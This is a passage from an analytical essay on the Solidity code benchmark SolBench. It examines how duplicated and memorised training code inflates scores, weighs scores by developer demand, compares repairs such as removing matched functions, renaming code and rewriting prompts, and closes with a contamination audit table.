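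Developers can also import common code, and someone who has imported a library has no reason to ask a model to write the functions in it. *LibScan* (2026) describes Solidity libraries as collections of reusable functions that other contracts can call. Contracts can also inherit functions from existing contracts, which *Satellite* (2025) calls a primary mechanism of reuse. According to *Demystifying the Composition and Code Reuse in Solidity Smart Contracts* (2023), developers increasingly rely on third-party packages to reduce costs.

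But importing has drawbacks. *Bridging the Gap* points out that a library may contain errors, that someone may compromise it later, and that developers may lose track of what their own contract does. General-purpose libraries can also include checks that a particular contract doesn't need. Importing may make a contract cheaper to deploy but more expensive to run. A developer who wants one small helper function could reasonably prefer to have a model write it into the contract.

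If most developers do import common functions, a practical benchmark should test whether a model can choose the right library function and call it correctly. Developers often get this wrong. *Bridging the Gap* cites an analysis of 1,018 contracts that found 905 cases of library misuse in 456 of them. SolBench tests this skill only when the body of a test function happens to call a library.

### Weighting functions by demand

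Even if most requests are for common functions, SolBench's score doesn't give those functions more weight. The benchmark removes duplicates, so a function with 5,000 copies counts as much as a function with one copy.

A score that takes frequency into account has the form

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

As before, *s*ᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of function *i*. In SolBench, every weight is 1. If the weights are copy counts, this becomes the earlier formula for a test that still contains its duplicates. (Allamanis notes that a tester can also keep the duplicates and give each of a function's *c* copies a weight of 1/*c*, which has the same effect as removing them.) The right weight for predicting how useful a model is would be the number of times developers ask for the function, which could be quite different from both 1 and the copy count.

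The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models have the following pass rates:

| Model | Common functions | Rare functions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% |
| B | 85% | 70% |

If common functions have a share *w* of the total weight, then

score of A = 95*w* + 40(1 − *w*) = 40 + 55*w*

score of B = 85*w* + 70(1 − *w*) = 70 + 15*w*.

If a quarter of the distinct functions are common, with about 20 copies each, and the rest have only one copy each, the common functions make up 87% of all copies. But if developers import most of the common functions they need, common functions might account for only 10% of requests to a model.

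| How functions are weighted | Share of common functions | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally, as in SolBench | 25% | 54% | 74% |
| By number of copies | 87% | 88% | 83% |
| By requests, if developers import most common code | 10% | 46% | 72% |

The two scores are equal when 40 + 55*w* = 70 + 15*w*, which gives a *w* of 0.75. Model A is therefore the better choice only if more than three-quarters of requests are for common functions. (The 87% is not the duplication rate, which would be 83% in this example.)

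Although SolBench weights its functions equally, common functions probably make up a larger share of the benchmark than of its source, because widely copied code was more likely to pass its executability check. But the same check removed many functions that depend on stored data, and most contracts exist to keep such data. Developers probably need at least as much help with these functions as with general-purpose helpers, so changing the weights wouldn't be enough to make SolBench representative.

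A count of requests also ignores how much each answer is worth. Suppose 80% of requests are for common functions. Model A then has a pass rate of 84% and model B one of 82%. If a correct common function saves the developer one minute, because finding and pasting it would have been quick, and a correct rare function saves ten, the average time saved per request is

A: 0.8 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.40 × 10 = 1.56 minutes

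B: 0.8 × 0.85 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.70 × 10 = 2.08 minutes.

Model B saves a third more time despite its lower pass rate. This figure leaves out the time developers lose on wrong answers, which would increase B's lead if errors in rare functions take longer to find.

### Recalled functions

Chen and colleagues are right that, for the developer, a recalled function that works is as good as any other, apart from possible licence problems. This is the strongest part of their argument. However, if recall is enough, a search engine might work as well as a language model.

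Allamanis recommends comparing models with a method that only memorises, such as looking up the most similar training examples. For SolBench, the tester could remove the test function's contract from DISL, then use a program that finds the remaining function with the most similar comment and signature and returns its body. If this program scored nearly as well as the models, their scores would mostly reflect how easy the functions are to find. A model should have some advantage, because it can adapt a function to the names in a new contract. The size of that advantage would be more informative than the model's score alone.

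The score also doesn't measure how well a model will do on new code. Two models might both pass 90% of SolBench, one by recalling functions and the other by working them out, and they would differ only when a developer asked for something original. Such requests may be common even in Solidity. The low clone rate that Khan and colleagues found may be partly due to their small corpus, but they also counted only functions of at least ten lines, which suggests that reuse is less common among longer functions.

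Newer and larger models mostly scored higher on SolBench, as they do on other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues could cite this as evidence that their results track general ability fairly well, and it does make it unlikely that the ranking reflects only exposure. But larger models also memorise more, so the same pattern would appear if recall contributed a lot to the scores.

Exposure can distort comparisons between models in particular. Allamanis warns that duplicates can make such comparisons unfair to smaller models. Language models also differ in their training data. If two models are equally good at new code but only one trained on DISL, that one will probably score higher on SolBench. A developer who mainly needs common functions should prefer it, but the difference in scores would be meaningless for someone who mostly writes original code.

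Training on duplicates may even make a model perform worse. In Allamanis's experiment on naming Java methods, the score on test files without copies rose from 44.7 to 46.0 when he also removed duplicates from the training data. He suggests that the model had used part of its capacity on the duplicates. The difference is small, and another of his models, which names variables, did better when trained with the duplicates. The models were also tiny by current standards.

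Another problem is that SolBench counts code as correct if it behaves like the original function, so a model that reproduces a flaw in the original passes, and one that repairs it may fail. *Maintaining Smart Contracts on Ethereum* cites a study by He and colleagues in which over 96% of contracts had duplicates and 9.7% of those contracts had similar vulnerabilities. Developers also copy code from question-and-answer sites, and *Analyzing the Impact of Copying-and-Pasting Vulnerable Solidity Code Snippets from Question-and-Answer Websites* (2024) describes a search of 323,328 deployed contracts for vulnerable snippets from two such sites.

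Code that is safe on one blockchain can also cause problems on another. *Copy-and-Paste?* examines contracts that developers reuse on Ethereum-compatible blockchains, which differ from Ethereum in some details. Across 905,948 contracts on six blockchains, problems caused by these differences had an average prevalence of about 17.7%. A model that recalls the Ethereum version word for word would reproduce these problems, and SolBench would mark the answer correct.

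On the other hand, widely copied code may well be safer than new code. Kondo and colleagues expect developers to reuse code from reputable sources because writing it from scratch could introduce bugs. A model that reproduces an OpenZeppelin function probably gives the developer what they want. But a high copy count doesn't distinguish OpenZeppelin's code from a popular template with a flaw, and popular code doesn't necessarily improve over time. Sannini and colleagues cite work by Mo and colleagues showing that developers rarely fix bugs in cloned contract code, unlike in traditional software.

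### What the effect of context suggests about recall

Chen and colleagues varied how much of the preceding contract code each model received, and the results give some indirect evidence about recall. The table shows pass@1 for four of the 14 models:

| Model | No context | 256 tokens | About 1,000 | About 4,000 | About 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.9% | 66.1% | 80.2% | 88.9% | 91.7% |
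| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 46.5% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 85.4% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.7% | 71.2% | 84.4% | 92.8% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51.9% | 77.3% | 89.2% | 95.7% | 97.2% |

GPT-4o-mini's score more than doubled with 4,000 tokens of context. Without context, most of its errors were undeclared identifiers, meaning names that the contract doesn't define. If the model could recall most functions from the comment and signature alone, it would recall the names in them too, and context would make little difference. So for at least 61% of the functions, the model could not reproduce the benchmark's copy from the prompt alone.

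A model that gets a function wrong without context may still have recalled a different copy of it. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a model used `ERC20Interface` where the contract had `ERC20`, and it got the function right once the prompt included the correct name. Both token contracts that Khan and colleagues show use `ERC20Interface`, so the wrong name was not a random invention. A model that had memorised a function from one of those contracts would make this mistake, but so would a model that had only learned which names are common. A model could therefore score low without context even if it had memorised a lot.

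Once GPT-4o-mini got the names right, the rest of the function was nearly always right too. Almost every function that compiled (could be translated into runnable code) also behaved like the original. Without context, 38.95% of its functions compiled and 38.88% passed. With 4,000 tokens of context, 89.20% compiled and 88.87% passed.

One explanation is that the functions are simple, as Chen and colleagues suggest when discussing why reasoning models had no advantage. Another is that the model knew them from training. The tests may also miss some errors, since the executability check confirmed that unchanged functions pass but didn't check whether wrong ones fail. They can catch at least some errors, since with 4,000 tokens of context, about 5% of DeepSeek-R1's functions compiled but failed the tests.

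Part of the effect of context clearly comes from supplying names. Chen and colleagues also tried giving the model the error message and a second attempt. With 256 tokens of context, this repair step raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 66.1% to 70.6%. The score reached 77.6% when they also searched the contract for names similar to the undeclared name and added at most two matching lines to the prompt. Two lines are unlikely to trigger recall of a whole memorised file, but they can easily contain the correct name.

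A few thousand tokens of context could also help in two other ways. Developers often copy whole contracts, so the context may have appeared in the training data just before the test function. A longer passage would then help the model identify which of several memorised versions to continue. The context may also contain a similar function that the model can imitate, such as `transfer` just above `transferFrom`. More than half of GPT-4o-mini's improvement came from the first 256 tokens. This fits all three explanations, because the nearest code tends to contain the most relevant names, the most similar functions and the text that immediately preceded the function in other copies.

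Comparing models doesn't settle the question either. Without context, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a 2023 model specialised in code, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3, a general model 100 times its size. With 4,000 tokens of context, the smaller model scored 7.5 points lower. It may have trained on proportionally more Solidity and so predicted the usual names more often. But within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the 7-billion-parameter version also outscored the 32-billion one without context, 43.5% to 42.2%, so such small differences may have other causes.

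A tester could separate the explanations by giving the model only the contract's declarations, which are the names and types of its variables and functions, without the function bodies. If GPT-4o-mini still scored close to 89%, missing names would explain most of the effect. If it scored much lower, the bodies of the earlier functions must matter, either as patterns to imitate or as a cue for recall. To tell these apart, the tester could then rename everything consistently throughout the contract, which preserves the patterns but disrupts the cue. Like other renaming tests, this would work less well for functions that exist in many renamed copies.

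The score with context is the relevant one for a developer whose editor sends the open file to the model, regardless of how the model uses that context. In 2025, GPT-5-mini already failed fewer than 3% of SolBench's functions with 32,000 tokens of context, so the benchmark leaves little room to show practical differences between newer models.

### Data on real requests

Allamanis writes that observing a tool in actual use would give the most accurate results, but that researchers rarely have the opportunity, so tests should imitate the conditions of use as closely as possible. For SolBench, the missing information is what Solidity developers ask models to do. A company that runs a coding assistant could provide it by drawing a random sample of requests from users who agree to take part, and recording the following for each:

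- whether the developer wanted a new function, a change to existing code, a repair or help with a library
- what code the assistant sent to the model as context
- how many copies of the requested function, if any, were in public contracts before the request
- whether the developer kept the answer, edited it, or replaced it with an import

The first item would show how much of the work resembles SolBench's task. The copy counts would give the share of requests that are for common functions, which is *w* in the example of models A and B. If 240 of 400 sampled requests were for common functions, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% range of about 55% to 65%. Because that whole range is below 75%, model B would be the better choice. If the estimate were 78%, the range would be 74% to 82%, which includes 75%, so the sample would be too small to decide between the two models.

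If the auditor counted copies by searching for the text of the model's answer, a model that reproduces a lot of memorized code would make requests look more common than they are. It would be better to search for the task the developer described, or for the version they finally kept.

Such data would still describe only one group of users at one time. Developers who find that a model is bad at original code may stop asking for it, so a log of requests partly reflects what the current tool can do. Developers may also ask for an entire contract instead of one function. The model then has to choose which parts to write and which to import, and a good answer might contain none of the common functions that SolBench tests.

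## Repairing the benchmark and reporting the result

A builder who finds that a mined benchmark is contaminated can either change the test or keep it and report the score in more detail. Changing the test takes work and usually also changes what it measures.

### Dropping the matched functions

The easiest repair is to delete every item that has a match in a training corpus. Without the 25.49% of functions that closely match code in The Stack, SolBench would still have about 21,475 functions, enough for a precise score.

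If a model already scores high, this deletion can hardly change the result. Let *S* be the full score and *o* the overlap. The score falls furthest if every function the model failed is among those that remain, so

largest possible drop = *o* × (1 − *S*) / (1 − *o*).

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5-mini had a pass@1 of 95.68% with 4,000 tokens of context. Removing the functions that have copies in The Stack could therefore lower its score by at most 0.2549 × 0.0432 / 0.7451, or 1.5 points. For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, which scored 69.49%, the limit is 10.4 points. A small drop wouldn't show that copies had little effect, because functions with copies outside The Stack would still be in the test.

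Stricter matching removes more copies. *RAPO-Sol* (2026), a study of Solidity code generation, describes a filter that standardises comments, spacing and names before discarding near-duplicates, but reports that models may still have trained on some of the test contracts. A strict filter also deletes more of the widely copied functions, which may be the ones developers need most.

### Using code from outside the usual training data

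A benchmark builder can instead look for code that model developers have avoided or can't get. *The Heap* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2025) collects GitHub code under copyleft licences, which require people who distribute software based on the code to share their changes or even their whole program. Companies therefore have a reason not to train on it. The collection covers 57 languages and has 32.7 million files, down from 97 million before exact duplicates were removed.

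A strong copyleft licence alone does little to keep code out of training data. In *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code*, Popescu (2025) found 38 million exact copies of files under such licences in six widely used training datasets with 514 million files. Katzy and colleagues therefore compared their files with five open corpora, including the first two versions of The Stack. They flagged exact duplicates and files with a Jaccard similarity above 0.7 on runs of seven characters. They did not delete the flagged files, so a tester can exclude only those that overlap with a particular model's training data.

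The comparison covers whole files, and Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates smaller than a file may remain. Anyone who mines functions from The Heap should therefore search for each function separately. The Heap also contains no Solidity, and nothing prevents a company from training on it later.

Private code is harder for model developers to obtain. Savenkov's collection has 4,687 repositories that companies developed as closed source, and he considers it unlikely that public training corpora include them. Company programmers paste public code too, so this code also needs to be searched for copied functions. Other researchers need a licence to access the collection, which makes it difficult for them to check a score. The code comes largely from business applications, so it may represent the work of company programmers well but offers little evidence about smart contracts.

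Private tests can also leak when they are used. Testing a commercial model normally requires sending the prompts to the company that runs it, and Meeus and colleagues note that training data increasingly comes from users' coding sessions. A tester would need an agreement that the company won't keep the prompts.

### Rewriting the prompts

If a model has memorised a function together with its comment, a new comment might make the function harder to recall. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *SolContractEval*, with 124 tasks in which a model must write a whole Solidity contract. Two experienced developers wrote new descriptions for every contract and function, partly to reduce the effect of memorisation. They kept the signatures because the tests replay real transactions and need the original function names.

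One of the six models, Gemini-2.0-Flash, still stopped with a "recitation" error in 12.54% of the tests. This error occurs when the model's output overlaps heavily with protected or very similar text from its training data. Ye and colleagues regard these stops as false alarms because standard contracts legitimately resemble each other, which may be right as a matter of copyright. For an audit, the stops show that a model can produce familiar code from an unfamiliar description, but not whether it recalled the code or worked out a standard solution that many programmers had also written.

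Rewriting a prompt changes one cue for recalling a function, but the model has still memorised the function's body. In Singh's experiment with leaked answers, rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain from training on those answers. The signature, the contract's variables and the surrounding code can also identify the function. *DyCodeEval* describes how to automate the rewriting with several language-model agents, which change the setting of a programming problem but keep its core logic. This produces more varied prompts at less expense, but a memorised solution will usually still work once it is adapted to the new setting.

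Rewriting comments by hand is slow. If two developers each spent five minutes on every comment in SolBench, they would need about 4,800 working hours in total. New comments can also be clearer than the originals, which makes the test easier and less like the code developers work with.

### Changing the code but not its behaviour

Another repair changes the code in the prompt without changing what it does. The function `average` could become:

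```python
def average(var1):
    var2 = 3 - 3
    var3 = 0
    while var3 < len(var1):
        var2 += var1[var3]
        var3 += 1
    return var2 / len(var1)
```

This version has new names, a subtraction in place of the constant 0, and a `while` loop in place of the `for` loop. Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, applied changes like these to several benchmarks. In CRUXEval, a model has to predict what a function returns for a given input, and in CodeNet it has to translate a program into another language. The table shows pass@1 for three of the ten models:

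| Benchmark and model | Original | Variables renamed | Constants replaced | Names, constants and loops changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, DeepSeek-V3 | 65.8% | 63.9% | 46.7% | 45.9% |
| CRUXEval, GPT-4o-mini | 53.6% | 51.8% | 34.5% | 31.3% |
| CRUXEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 65.5% | 63.6% | 40.3% | 37.3% |
| CodeNet, DeepSeek-V3 | 94.7% | 96.7% | 87.0% | 78.9% |
| CodeNet, GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 92.2% | 72.5% | 70.7% |
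| CodeNet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 92.7% | 92.8% | 74.3% | 58.2% |

These drops do not estimate how much the original scores were inflated. Renaming the variables, which should disrupt recall, made little difference to these models, while writing 5 as 7 − 2 lowered scores by up to 25 points. Part of that difference must come from the added arithmetic. The original and changed scores also seem to cover different sets of programs. Guan and colleagues scored each change only on the programs it could alter, which for constants was 455 of CRUXEval's 800, but they give a single original score for each model. If programs with constants or loops are harder than the rest, scores on them would have been lower even without any change.

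One combination of changes also reversed the ranking of the Qwen2.5-Coder models. On the original CodeNet, they ranked by size, with the 32-billion-parameter version first, followed by the 14-billion and 7-billion ones. Guan and colleagues suggest that contamination may have distorted the original ranking, but the combination could be applied to at most 134 programs, so chance could explain part of the reversal.

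The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that the repair works. Training a small Qwen model on CRUXEval for 20 passes roughly tripled its score on the original benchmark, but had almost no effect on its score on the version with changed names, constants and loops. However, the model trained on only one version of each program, whereas a popular function has many slightly different copies in public code.

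Unnatural code is another problem. One of the changes adds conditions such as `(8 > 6) or (8 < 6)`, which no programmer would normally write. Guan and colleagues ignored naturalness because they know of no reliable way to measure it and consider it secondary to testing whether a model understands code. But a benchmark meant to predict practical usefulness can't treat naturalness as secondary, because a model that struggles with pointless conditions may still do well on everything a developer gives it.

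*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models repaired Java bugs before and after changes to the code. The changes were limited to types that people had rated as natural, such as replacing names with synonyms. On Defects4J, which is old and widely published, the success rate fell by between 4.1% for GPT-4o and 16.0% for Llama 3.1. It fell less on GitBug-Java, whose bugs date from 2023. The drops also correlated with the probability the models assigned to the original code.

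This comparison is stronger evidence of memorisation than a drop on one benchmark would be. However, the newer set is an imperfect control because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, could have trained on bugs from 2023. De Koning and colleagues recommend using both measures together.

Small changes may leave a program recognisable to a model. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) reports a test that mostly inserted harmless code, such as extra comments and imports, and warns that stable results are not strong evidence against memorisation. Models can also learn to handle altered benchmarks. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites research in which models coped with altered wording because they had already trained on altered versions. Even a thorough rewrite may not stop a model from recalling the logic. Meeus and colleagues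 looked for training functions whose behaviour a model reproduced in clearly different code, when a similar model that hadn't trained on that data could not. They found this for 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the model and dataset.

A more basic problem with this repair is that SolBench has the model write the function body and accepts any body that behaves like the original, so rewriting the reference answer doesn't change which answers pass. A tester could rename `balances` to `holdings` throughout a contract, but a model that had memorised `return balances[who]` would only have to substitute the new name.

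To make a memorised body fail, the tester has to change what the function must do, for example by asking for a transfer function that also deducts a 1% fee. SolBench's testing tools would then need only a new reference function, because they generate the test inputs automatically. But someone has to write each reference function, and if most of them do unusual things, the benchmark will no longer represent ordinary contracts.

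### Keeping every function and splitting the score

The alternative is to leave the test as it is and report how the score varies with exposure. The builder stores two facts with each function: how many copies the source had, and whether a search found a match in a training corpus. A tester can then group results that already exist. For one model on SolBench, with invented group sizes and scores, the result might look like this:

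| Copies in the source | Close match in The Stack | No close match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% of 700 | 80% of 8,300 |
| 2 to 10 | 88% of 2,400 | 86% of 9,600 |
| 11 to 100 | 93% of 3,300 | 92% of 3,300 |
| More than 100 | 97% of 950 | 96% of 275 |
| All | 91.0% of 7,350 | 84.7% of 21,475 |

The matched functions score 6.3 points higher overall, but only one to four points higher within each row. The average difference within rows, weighted by the number of matched functions in each, is 1.6 points. Most of the overall gap therefore arises because matched functions tend to have more copies.

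Exposure may have added more than 1.6 points to the matched functions' score, since it could also account for part of the rise from the first row to the last. A control model trained on little Solidity would help separate the effect of exposure from differences in difficulty. The sampling error for the 275 functions in the last row is about 2.3 points either way, so the one-point difference there isn't meaningful.

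The plain score in this example is 86.3%. If the four rows accounted for 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% of developers' requests in a log, the usage-weighted score would be 84.2%. Reporting both scores lets readers see how much the result depends on the mix of functions. A developer who mostly writes unusual code can look at the first row instead.

Ye and colleagues already report scores by type of contract. For tokens that follow the common ERC20 standard, the average pass@1 was 6.5 points higher than the average for all tasks. Copy counts would show how closely this advantage tracks the amount of copying, although standard tokens may also score higher because they are simpler.

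Splitting the score does not remove contamination, and readers may still quote only the total. The tester could also choose groups that make a model look good. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, suggest stating whether the benchmark supplied the groups, the tester fixed them before scoring, or someone defined them afterwards. They also ask for each group's size, score and margin of error.

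### How often builders and testers take such care

Most code benchmarks lack even basic checks. In *Position*, Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and found that 79.8% had taken no account of contamination, and 67.1% either hadn't removed duplicates or didn't mention doing so. Some benchmark developers may have done this work without reporting it. The paper gives the total as 572 beside these figures, so the percentages may not cover every benchmark in the survey.

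The number of new benchmarks with manual quality checks rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025. Cao and colleagues offer builders a checklist of 55 criteria, and all 49 people who answered their questionnaire agreed that such a checklist is necessary. Researchers who use benchmarks are often no more careful than those who build them. Katzy and colleagues cite a study that found only 10% of investigations using language models removed test data that duplicated the training data.

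Angulo and colleagues examined what people disclose when they publish a score. Two coders read 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, and assessed the first capability score in each. Results by group appeared in 39% of the documents. Only two documents (5%) fully described measures against test items in the training data, and another 16% mentioned the problem. The 39% is a rough figure because the coders often disagreed about what counted as reporting by group.

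The study distinguishes five ways in which a model can get information about the answers:

- The test items are in its training data.
- The material behind the items is in its training data.
- It trained on data from after the event that the item asks about.
- It trained on many items of the same pattern.
- It finds the answer during the test.

None of the 38 documents covered all five. Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test private prevents only the first. A mined benchmark is especially open to the second, since its functions were public before anyone made them into a test. The last matters when the model works as an agent, because an agent with internet access could look up a SolBench contract on Etherscan. Angulo and colleagues therefore want a disclosure form with each score, not just each benchmark.

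The form accepts "unknown" as an answer, preferably with a reason: nobody outside the company could check, nobody has checked, or the company won't say. This is sensible for commercial models, because many testers would have to guess if they were required to declare a score clean or contaminated.

### An audit report for SolBench

The report below covers one score, GPT-5-mini's pass@1 with 4,000 tokens of context. "Supplied" marks information given in Chen and colleagues' paper, and "calculated" marks information derived from their figures.

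| Entry | SolBench | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One Solidity function with its comment, signature and body | Supplied |
| Source and size | 28,825 functions in 7,604 contracts, taken from DISL | Supplied |
| Duplication rate before removal | 86.85% of all extracted functions | Supplied |
| | 95.9% of functions that passed the executability check | Calculated |
| Duplication rate after removal | 0% for identical full text | Calculated |
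| | Near-duplicates: unknown, not checked | Missing |
| Matching rule for overlap | Jaccard similarity of at least 0.9 | Supplied |
| | Type of token run, and whether comments count | Missing |
| Corpora searched | Solidity part of The Stack | Supplied |
| | Remaining contracts in DISL | Missing |
| Overlap | 25.49% | Supplied |
| | Share of matches confirmed by hand | Missing |
| Model's exposure to the source contracts | Unknown, can't be checked from outside | Missing |
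| Test conditions | One attempt, default settings, preceding code only | Supplied |
| Overall score | 95.68% | Supplied |
| | Sampling error of about 0.2 points either way | Calculated |
| Score by copy count | Unknown, not reported | Missing |
| Score by overlap | Unknown, not reported | Missing |
| | At least 94.2% on functions without a close match | Calculated |
| Usage-weighted score | Unknown, needs data on requests | Missing |
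| Estimated inflation | Unknown, not estimated | Missing |
| Intended use | Testing whether completed functions behave correctly | Supplied |
| | Limits for new code and for functions that need stored data | Missing |

Chen and colleagues report more information than most benchmark builders do, and also state that their benchmark doesn't assess readability, ease of maintenance or the cost of running a contract. Most of the missing information concerns how the copies relate to the scores.

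Several of these gaps would take little time or money to fill. The benchmark is public, so anyone with access to DISL can count the copies of each function and search the remaining contracts for near-duplicates. Grouping the scores requires a pass or fail result for each function. If nobody has kept these results, a tester can run the models again. Chen and colleagues put the cost of a GPT-4o-mini run with about 8,000 tokens of context at $21.97, although a full-context run with Claude Opus 4.1 would cost about $5,286. Checking 400 matches by hand might take two people a few days.

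Estimating the inflation would take more work because it requires a control model. GPT-5-mini also failed only about 1,250 of the 28,825 functions, which leaves few failures to compare.
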